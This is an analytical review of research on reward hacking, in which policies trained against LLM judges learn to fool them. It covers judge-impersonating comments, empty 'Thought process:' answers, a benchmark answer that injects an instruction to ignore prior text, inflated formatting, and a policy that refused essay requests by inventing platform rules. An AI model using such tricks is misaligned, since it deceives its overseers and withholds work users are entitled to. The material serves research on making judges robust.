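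Even then, hacking didn't occur in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, and the pass rate rose clearly in only three. In those three runs, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Longer answers may have been a shared feature that helped fool the judge, but Zhou didn't measure their effect separately.

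### A judge that could have solved the problems

The Qwen judge could solve 93% of the test problems by itself, so it wasn't accepting wrong answers for lack of ability. When told to recompute each answer and reject when unsure, it still had a false-positive rate of 0.72 on a sample of 128 questions. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing reduced the rate to 0.012, even though the policy's answer was still in view.

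A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only exact matches will pass a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. The judge that was only told to recompute had a false-positive rate ten times that, so seeing the answer must have influenced its working. This is good evidence that the weakness lies in how the judge reaches a verdict. When Zhou trained a policy on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

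The remedy only works if the judge can solve the task and a program can check whether the answers match. Zhou also tested it on programming problems, by selecting whichever of 16 programs the judge ranked first. Making the judge commit to its own solution first narrowed the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The gap widened from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, which got most of the problems wrong.

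### Whether judges share one idea of plausibility

If all judges respond to the same kind of plausibility, a panel should be little safer than a single judge. Zhou combined a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three did. After a policy was trained against the Qwen judge alone, the panel still accepted 55% of the policy's wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three runs.

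The 55% is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it seems. In that run, the three judges separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their verdicts had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%, so most of the 55% comes from each judge being lenient. The same calculation for the untrained policy gives 24%, but the panel accepted 44%, so the judges already agreed about which wrong answers to accept before training began. Training also created new cases. Of the 255 wrong answers that newly convinced all three judges, 117 replaced answers that had convinced none of them.

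Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that played no part in training rose from 56% to 85%. Stronger judges may not make a panel more independent, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

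Wang's results are more mixed. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, and those from one of the two policies fooled it less often than ordinary wrong answers did. Answers that had fooled the larger Qwen2.5 judges transferred partially. Zhou proves that no ordinary voting rule can protect a panel of judges, but the proof assumes that a single signal of plausibility drives every judge. That assumption looks doubtful for weak judges, which may each favor different features in a solution.

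### Judge quality and the depth of hacking

Wang tested whether hacking depends on the judge itself or on the gap in ability between judge and policy. Kenton and colleagues had argued that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with 42 runs across 12 policy-judge pairings. The smaller policy initially solved 33% of held-out problems and the larger one 61%.

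Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones before training. The depth of hacking was

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training and FPR is its average over steps 101 to 150. For the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86, so h is about 0.81.

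Policies fooled better judges less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between judge quality and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less deeply, but size predicted depth poorly across families. Against the smaller policy, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo).

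This doesn't settle whether judge quality or the gap matters more. Wang defined the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUROC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the gap equals judge quality minus one of two constants, so the two measures are hard to tell apart. Depth had a correlation of −0.30 with the gap, and the interval for the difference between this correlation and the one with judge quality reaches zero. One planned comparison counts against the gap. The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger gap in the judge's favour than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, yet it reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger policy.

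Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about a weak judge overseeing a much stronger model, the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind.

Wang also trained both policies on the answer key. The larger one gained about five percentage points of accuracy, so the judge's reward seems to have limited its improvement. The smaller one made no detectable gain, so its flat accuracy under the judges may have had other causes.

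### Earlier evidence from human raters

People can make the same mistake as these judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models against stand-ins for human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. People accepted 65% of the trained models' wrong answers to questions about long stories, up from 41% before training, and 48% of their wrong programs, up from 30%. The models' accuracy barely improved, but they made more consistent arguments for wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read.

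Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They examined the original code and found that the reward model never saw the stories, and that the policy saw such short extracts that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable. When they used full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended the setup as realistic, because people with limited time can't check long texts either.

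Later work is consistent with the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### Whether plausibility counts as a universal hack

Sounding plausible is a general skill, but the plausible mistakes are specific to each question. If "plausible" only means "likely to convince this judge", plausibility is a universal hack by definition and the label is uninformative. To avoid this, someone has to be able to recognise the behaviour without relying on the judge's verdict.

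In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 judges an image, a question and a fixed answer, and varied only the explanation. The judges accepted about 58% of wrong answers on average without an explanation and about 70% with a plain justification, a hack gain of nearly 13 points. Vague filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than plain justification, and the techniques with the strongest rhetoric had no larger effect than the rest.

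Giving reasons that fit the question is therefore a behaviour anyone can recognise, even though it has no fixed wording, and on average it makes judges accept more wrong answers. It is a good candidate for a universal hack against most of these judges, although two of the 14 accepted fewer wrong answers when they came with explanations. Explanations also raised acceptance of right answers by about 11 points, so the judges mostly became more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. The policies in Zhou's and Wang's studies already explained their answers, so their gains must have come from something else.

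Training can spread a single recognisable habit, such as inventing evidence, even when each piece of evidence suits only one case. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used GRPO to train small models as prosecutors in historical trials, rewarding them for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. With a stubborn juror, the models went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. They also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they had not trained on. We can't calculate a hack gain from this experiment, because the prosecutors always argued for conviction and so there were no wrong answers.

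Wang's runs give another reason to think that the policies learned something general. A run of 150 steps with eight problems each draws only 1,200 times from a training set of 5,473 problems, so the policy would rarely, if ever, train on the same problem twice, and it had almost no chance to reinforce a mistake on the question where it first worked. Yet in four of the 12 pairings the judge ended up accepting at least 98% of wrong answers, and acceptance also rose on held-out problems wherever Wang recorded it. Whatever the policies learned must have carried over between questions, though it could have been several habits instead of one.

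A rise in the judge's false-positive rate might also mean only that the policy has learned to write clearly. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of coherent wrong answers and 20% of garbled ones. If training cuts the garbled share of wrong answers from 50% to 5%, the false-positive rate rises from 55% to 86.5%. Coherence would then have a hack gain of 70 points and meet the definition of a universal hack. But the label wouldn't be very useful, because good answers are coherent too, so a developer couldn't filter out coherence as they could a stock phrase.

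An experiment could test whether the judge is fooled by the trained policy's writing or by its choice of mistakes. The experimenter would have the trained and untrained policies each write solutions leading to the other's wrong answers. If the judge accepted the trained policy's solutions more often on most unseen questions, whichever mistake they contained, that would be strong evidence for a universal hack, and stronger still if the advantage remained when the solutions being compared were equally coherent. If acceptance depended on the mistake, whichever policy wrote the solution, the trained policy would have learned to make errors that are hard to notice, and there would be no single habit to isolate.

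Even a clear result for small policies might not hold for stronger policies or longer training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, given enough training, learned adversarial patterns that worked on much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A policy may learn to make plausible mistakes first and find a reusable trick later.

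## Whether a trick learned on some questions works on others

The accounts in the previous sections lead to different predictions about what happens after a trick is first rewarded. If training favours tricks that work on many questions, the trick should soon appear in answers to the rest of the training set and to questions the policy has never seen. If judges simply accept plausible answers, the policy may learn little that carries over to other questions beyond how to make plausible mistakes.

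For a trick to carry over, the judge must have the same weakness on many questions, and the policy must use the trick on questions where it has never earned a reward. Researchers can test the judge by searching for text that fools it, without training a policy.

### Tricks that people found by searching

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would raise a judge's score for any text that ended with it. Their judge was FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters that scored summaries and chat replies from 1 to 5. The search built the phrase one word at a time:

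$$\delta_{l+1} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[s(x + \delta_{1:l} + \delta)\right]$$

Here x is a text, s is the judge's score and δ₁:ₗ is the phrase so far. At each step, the search tries every word in an English word list and keeps the one that gives the highest average score across texts. A word that helps only one text raises the average only slightly, so the search tends to keep words that work on many texts. Reinforcement learning also maximises an average over questions, but it can select only from what the policy already produces.

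Raina and colleagues searched for a phrase using 40 summaries of 20 passages, then tested it on summaries of the other 80 passages. Adding four words raised the average score from 3.73 to 4.74, enough to put almost any summary first among the 16 for its passage. The phrases also raised scores from Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, although no search had used those models. On these models, the phrases worked best when the task was to rate whether a chat reply followed from the conversation, and had mixed success on summaries.

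The phrases were much less effective when the judge had to choose the better of two texts. They raised a text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that fooling the judge is harder in a comparison because the phrase has to work whatever the other text is.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model", a program that gives the same answer to every request, to three benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 requests. A different constant answer replaced the comparison itself. It imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, told the judge to ignore what came before, and supplied a fake request to output nothing, along with two empty answers. The judge then compared the empty answers instead of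 the real ones. Because the empty answers were identical, it picked the one listed first, which the fake layout had labelled as the null model's.

This answer won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's adjustment for length. Zheng and colleagues raised that to 86.5% by adding a prefix they found by random search on ten requests from another dataset. The best verified score by a real model was 57.5%. The trick works across questions because the judge grades a different question from the one asked.

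*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) later tested 15 kinds of attack on ten judge models and found that no model family was robust to all of them.

Even so, a policy may not find such tricks in training. Raina and colleagues' phrases read so unnaturally that a simple test for improbable text caught most of them. If each word had a one in 1,000 chance of following the last, a policy would write a given four-word phrase about once in a trillion answers. Lyu and colleagues predict which trick will become common using a measure they call exposure, which would be practically zero for such a phrase, however well it fools the judge.

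### Empty answers that judges accept

A policy is much more likely to find a trick by chance if the trick uses ordinary words. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten very short answers that contain no solution. Some were only symbols, such as a colon, and others were "reasoning openers", such as "Thought process:", with nothing after them. The judge saw the reference answer and only had to say whether the submitted answer matched it.

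The table shows how often six judges accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Each judge gave one verdict per question with no random sampling, so the percentages are shares of questions.

| Judge | General subjects | Open-ended reasoning | Grade-school maths | High-school competition maths | AIME (olympiad-level maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 68.3 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 82.3 |
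| Llama 3 70B | 73.0 | 76.1 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 | 20.3 | 14.7 | 24.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| o1 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 34.0 | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 23.8 | 34.4 |

This opener is a universal hack on all five sets of questions for the two largest open models. For the other judges, it works on a minority of questions, and sometimes only on certain kinds. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it on a third of the olympiad-level problems but almost never on general subjects. A developer who tested this judge on only one subject could easily be wrong about how vulnerable it was.

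Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept empty answers, even when given the correct one, because they solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the submitted answer. If so, the judge makes the same mistake whatever the question is about, and any opener that lets it work out its own solution should fool it.

Some evidence supports this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for the ten empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning. If the explanation is right, judges should also accept more empty answers on problems they can solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate does fall as the three maths sets get harder, from 88% to 79% to 54%, but Llama 3 70B's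 rises slightly, from 83% to 89%.

Rejecting known strings won't protect a judge, because similar strings can also fool it. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three of their openers, then tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. On grade-school maths, GPT-4o accepted them 26% of the time on average. Asking the judge to reason before deciding and taking the majority of five verdicts had inconsistent effects. Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate fell from 51% to 5% on general subjects, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 88% on grade-school maths.

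Training the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each down to its first sentence and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all of them. The resulting judge accepted each of the ten empty answers at most 2.9% of the time on every set of questions. None of the ten appeared in the added examples, so judges can evidently learn to reject a whole class of tricks from only some examples of it. Fine-tuning on the ordinary examples alone had already lowered the highest acceptance rate from 31% to 11.5%.

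### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues started testing empty answers because one of their policies had begun to produce them. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the web, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They noticed that its answers fell below 30 tokens early in training and stayed there.

After training, the policy answered 5,000 other questions from the same collection. For 94% of them it wrote only "Thought Process:", and for most of the rest it wrote some version of a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

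This is unusually clear evidence of transfer across questions. The policy made a single pass through the training set, writing four answers to each question, so a reward for an opener could only help on questions it had not yet seen. The trick was also close to what the policy already did. Solutions often begin with words like these, so the policy only had to stop writing sooner.

The training method, REINFORCE, may have contributed to the collapse. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't compare answers to the same question with one another, so a question on which all four answers pass can still push the policy towards the trick. A small penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent the collapse.

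Only the judge used in training scored the trained policy, so the run doesn't show that the trick transfers to other judges. The table gives partial evidence on transfer, since Llama 3 70B accepts the same opener on most questions while GPT-4o rejects it on most. The run also doesn't show how common this outcome is, because it was only one run, and Zhao and colleagues compare it with another that didn't collapse.

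### Formatting that carried over to a second dataset

A subtler trick turned up by accident in a project on teaching models when to decline a question. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 GRPO runs, pairing four starting models with four mixtures of training tasks. One mixture contained only HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o decided the reward by comparing each answer with the reference. Su also used the same judge and grading instructions to test the policies on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that no run used for training.

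One run trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. The share of answers that the judge accepted barely changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, it rose from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA.

Su checked each answer by searching it for the reference answer or its main words. The SimpleQA figures come from a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training.

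| Policy | Judge accepts | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA alone | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on a mixture with 45% HotpotQA | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on HotpotQA alone | 4.0% | 4.0% |

In the second row, the judge accepted 47 answers, about 40 of which did not contain the reference. The 6.7% is a share of all 150 answers, although the post's opening summary calls it a share of the accepted ones. Word matching is a rough check, but it would have to be very inaccurate to explain a gap this large.

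The judge accepted about 95% of answers on the training curve but only 31.3% in the final sample, which was measured separately. Su calls the final sample cleaner but doesn't explain why its figure is so much lower. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Five repeat gradings of the same answers averaged 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and a sample of 150 questions would normally be within about seven points of the true rate. The policy may have used the trick less by the end, or the answers may have been generated differently for the two measurements. In either case, the evidence for a hack is strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

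The policy's answers used headings, bold text, bullet points and sections called "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented context section, compared with at most 13%. To test whether this formatting affected acceptance, Su had GPT-4o restructure other policies' answers without changing their content, then graded them again. Acceptance of the untrained policy's SimpleQA answers rose from 5.3% to 17.3%.

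That is close to a direct measurement of hack gain, since nearly all those answers were wrong. But GPT-4o knows more facts than a 4-billion-parameter model and may have corrected some answers while restructuring them, and Su doesn't give the share of restructured answers that contained the reference answer. Even if none of the 12-point gain came from such corrections, it is less than half of the hacked policy's 26-point rise. The invented context may account for much of the rest, in which case the trick was partly false evidence. Su suggests that the hacked policy had already found the format the judge scored highest, because restructuring its answers lowered its HotpotQA score by four points. But restructuring raised its SimpleQA score by ten points.

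The trick clearly carried over between sets of questions. In the final samples, acceptance rose by 26 points on SimpleQA and by 27 points on HotpotQA (from 24.0% to 50.7%), so the policy kept nearly all of its advantage on the unfamiliar set. GPT-4o graded both sets, so the run provides no evidence that the trick works on other judges.

It is harder to explain why the other runs didn't learn the trick. Twelve of the 16 used the HotpotQA reward, and some of the policies that stayed normal used headings in up to a fifth of their answers. If formatting raised acceptance by 7 to 13 points on HotpotQA, as the restructuring test suggests, it should have spread in more than one run, according to the argument from shared weights. The mixed runs may have stopped too soon, because at 45% HotpotQA a policy needs about 890 steps to train on as many of these questions as the hacked policy did in 400.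 This can't explain why the three other models trained on HotpotQA alone didn't learn the trick.

Su later replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. Su never saw the behaviour again in many further runs with different models, data and prompts. The shorter prompt may have fixed the problem, or the hack may just be rare. If one run in 12 develops it whatever the prompt, there is a 35% chance that 12 further runs would all avoid it, so the number of further runs matters. Su doesn't report repeating the original run with the original judge, which would show whether the hack arose by chance.

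Formatting habits can also spread to questions where they do harm. In *RLAR* (2026), policies trained on several tasks with learned reward models had to mark their final answers with hash signs on one set of maths problems and put them in a box on another. They ended up using the box for both and scored zero on the first set. The experiment doesn't show that the box raised the reward, so the habit may not have been a hack. In the same study, policies trained with a GPT-5 judge gave answers 30% longer than those of policies trained partly on rule-based rewards.

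### Refusals that fooled other judges

The best evidence for a trick that works across both questions and judges comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. They used general requests with no answer key, such as writing an essay, so a large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, then trained policies against the smaller judges.

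Policies trained against the small judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned close to the maximum from them on 1,000 unseen requests, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Whatever the policies had learned carried over to new questions but not to this stronger judge. Training against larger judges delayed the fall in gold-standard scores but did not prevent it.

The other small judges reasoned before scoring, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Policies trained against these judges scored well with both their training judge and the gold-standard judge. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers of a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had stopped doing what users asked.

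One request was for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, saying that platform rules forbade essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and a made-up rule against writing 350-word texts or advising people on their habits. The gold-standard judge treated the rule as real and decided that the refusal deserved a high score, possibly 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and the policy used the same strategy in all of them.

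The answers share only their structure. The policy writes a new rule to fit each request, so a filter for a fixed phrase could miss the trick, although a person would recognise the pattern after reading a few answers. The judge already had instructions to give very low marks to answers designed to win a high score. Liu, Yu and colleagues added rules against this exact strategy, but it still worked.

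The late takeoff is what we'd expect from a rare trick. Under the growth rule given earlier, a trick that starts in one answer in 10,000 and becomes common around step 800 would still appear in only one answer in 500 at step 760. Someone reading a hundred answers then would probably miss it. The starting rate is invented, but any rare trick would follow a similar curve.

Liu, Yu and colleagues then tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored 39.1% on difficult programming and maths requests, but that score isn't directly comparable with the one for creative writing because those requests use a stronger baseline model.

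A second policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2%. GPT-4.1 itself scores only 60.6% on the difficult requests. The second policy added invented requirements to the user's request and met them in its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which counted against the rival answer. Like Zheng and colleagues' constant answer, both policies succeeded by changing what the judge thought the task was. This may be why comparing two answers offered so little protection.

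A trick that also fools the gold-standard judge is weaker evidence of a weakness that judges share than one that also fools GPT-4.1, which took no part in any of the training. The small judge had learned to reason like the gold-standard judge and probably picked up its blind spots. A further experiment supports this explanation. Two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges agreed with the gold-standard judge almost equally well, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Only one had trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and only the policies trained against that one also fooled the gold-standard judge. Tricks that fool the training judge won't necessarily fool GPT-4.1, however, since the policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard.

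### Where question-specific hacks could hide

Universal hacks are probably over-represented among the published cases because they are easier to notice. The hacks described above all came to light because something looked odd. One policy's answers shrank to a few words, another's score jumped from 5% to 95%, and an 8-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones while refusing to do the work. The comments impersonating the judge in Google DeepMind's runs are also easy to spot in the transcripts. Hacks that each work on only one question would raise the training score gradually, and each would look like an ordinary wrong answer.

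Less conspicuous tricks could easily go unnoticed. With the maths policies in Wang's study, even tracing each error didn't reveal whether the policies shared a hidden habit.

In Zhao and colleagues' run, the policy saw each question only once, so it had little opportunity to learn question-specific hacks. A run that repeated the questions many times might give different results.

Su's 11 other runs with a HotpotQA reward look normal when compared with reference answers, but their policies could still have learned question-specific hacks. The comparison uses small evaluation samples, where a mistake that fools GPT-4o on one training question is unlikely to appear, so the runs would look just as normal if each policy had learned a few hundred such mistakes. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' study, the policies trained against judges that scored immediately also earned rising rewards on new requests.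 Question-specific hacks alone can't explain those scores, though the policies may have learned several habits rather than one.

Models trained with reinforcement learning can also learn a general skill at finding loopholes, rather than a fixed trick. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to find loopholes in historical regulations, and their skill carried over to invented regulations they had never seen.

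After a universal trick has taken over, a policy's answers won't show whether it used question-specific hacks earlier, because a policy that answers every question with the same two words no longer makes the mistakes that might once have fooled the judge. To look for those hacks, a researcher would need copies of the policy saved before the trick took over, and would have to check the answers the judge accepted on the training questions themselves.

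## Whether a debate opponent removes judge-hacking or takes it up

A judge that falls for the same trick on every question might stop if someone pointed the trick out. In debate training, a critic can do this. A proposer writes a solution, the critic attacks it and a weaker model judges it, as in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, but in debate training the proposer and critic also learn from the verdicts. If the proposer earns a reward of r, the critic earns 1 − r, so each can gain only at the other's expense.

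Debate was proposed in 2018, but many of the experiments since then have used models that weren't trained to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training a single model to argue its case unopposed produced no such gain. The experimenters assigned each debater a side, which was wrong half the time, so the results can't show whether debate makes a model's own answers more correct.

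### Tricks on both sides

Debate should work better against a proposer's universal hacks than against its question-specific ones. If the proposer impersonates the judge in every solution, one stock reply from the critic could expose the trick each time. Because the weights are shared across questions, training should favour that reply as much as it favours the trick. A question-specific error, such as a wrong sum, needs its own refutation, which the critic can write only if it can do the sum.

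The critic also trains against the judge, though, and can learn tricks of its own. A proposer's trick makes the judge accept wrong solutions, while a critic's trick makes the judge reject right ones. Suppose that each trick changes the judge's verdict g of the time on the solutions where it helps and makes no difference on the rest. If the proposer gets a share a of its solutions right, the tricks raise the two players' average rewards by

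$$\Delta_{\text{proposer}} = (1-a)\,g \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{critic}} = a\,g$$

If g is 40 points and a is 75%, the proposer gains 10 points from its trick and the critic gains 30. As the proposer gets better at the task, it gains less from hacking the judge and the critic gains more. An honest critic also has fewer real errors to point out, and it earns no reward for conceding that a solution is right.

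### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues published the largest test of this kind in August 2026. They used a private set of maths problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, half for training and half for validation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had frozen weights and could solve about 67% of the validation problems by itself. The policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

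They compared three ways of training the policy. In the baseline, the judge reads only the proposer's solution. In debate, it also reads a critique, and in some runs a rebuttal from the proposer. In the third, RLVR, an answer key replaces the judge. A single policy plays both proposer and critic under different prompts, and each role can reason at length in text that neither the judge nor the opponent sees.

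The judge votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is right, and the proposer's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Critiques and rebuttals have a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a player that exceeds the limit receives a penalty in proportion to the excess.

To track how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

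$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}}$$

TPR and FPR are again the shares of correct and incorrect solutions, respectively, that the judge accepts. *a* is the share of all solutions that are correct, and *q* is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The measure suits debate because it falls when a proposer gets incorrect solutions accepted or a critic gets correct ones rejected. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this score during training.

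### What the policy learned without a critic

In the baseline, which had no critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while comments impersonating the judge spread to nearly every solution. The judge's MCC declined steadily. Some comments impersonated a critic instead. The policy also began to write with great authority, rely on mathematical shortcuts and declare some problems flawed.

Although the judge's weights did not change, its written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to about 500 and became more superficial. The policy may therefore have learned, in part, to write solutions that the judge doesn't check.

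One late solution concerns a secretary who receives nine letters in order during the day and always types the one on top of the pile. Letter 8 is done before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible afterwards. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, counted the subsets of the other seven letters and answered 2⁷, or 128. In fact letter 9 might already be done, or might arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the right answer is

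$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

After its calculation, the policy added imaginary remarks in which the critic finds no flaws and the judge follows the argument, along with the comment "Easy win". The judge accepted the solution. Its verdict repeats the faulty count and doesn't mention the remarks, so we can't tell from this example alone whether the remarks or the plausible mathematics convinced the judge.

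### What changed with a critic

With a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table shows peak accuracy on the validation problems.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and RLVR, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to one problem as independent. They care more that debate's accuracy did not decline after its peak. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak has value beyond the two-point gain.

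The proposer did not develop the hacks seen in the baseline, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it minimised an expression by assuming that a variable could reach the lowest value that one condition allowed. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that, at this value, an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root. The judge checked the claim and ruled against the proposer. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

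Slower training may explain some of the difference. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Each step may therefore have changed the proposer's solutions only about an eighth as much as in the baseline, which would also delay any hack. But accuracy had levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, and no hack spread during the rest of the run. When Kenton and colleagues matched saved copies of the two players against each other, they found little sign that either improved consistently after that point. A baseline with the same reduced learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

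Critics also seem to help judges before any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on programming problems and grid puzzles. In three pairings, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with showing it only the proposer's arguments. The share of right answers it rejected barely changed.

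In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate had no effect. Those judges also checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's disagreement instead of verifying it. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful even if the critic hasn't been trained to win.

### Weaker judges and rebuttals

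Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a handicapped judge, which had no hidden reasoning and had to give its verdict in fewer than 50 words. It was unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on what the players wrote. Without a critic, the policy quickly hacked the judge, using comments such as "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. Accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest with a rebuttal. Training with the handicapped judge, a critique and a rebuttal produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone.

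The critic's behaviour was worse than these results suggest. Against the handicapped judge, it mostly bluffed: it made up quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge. When the proposer could reply, the proposer also used capitals and accusations, but the judge's verdicts improved and seemed to focus more on mathematical details.

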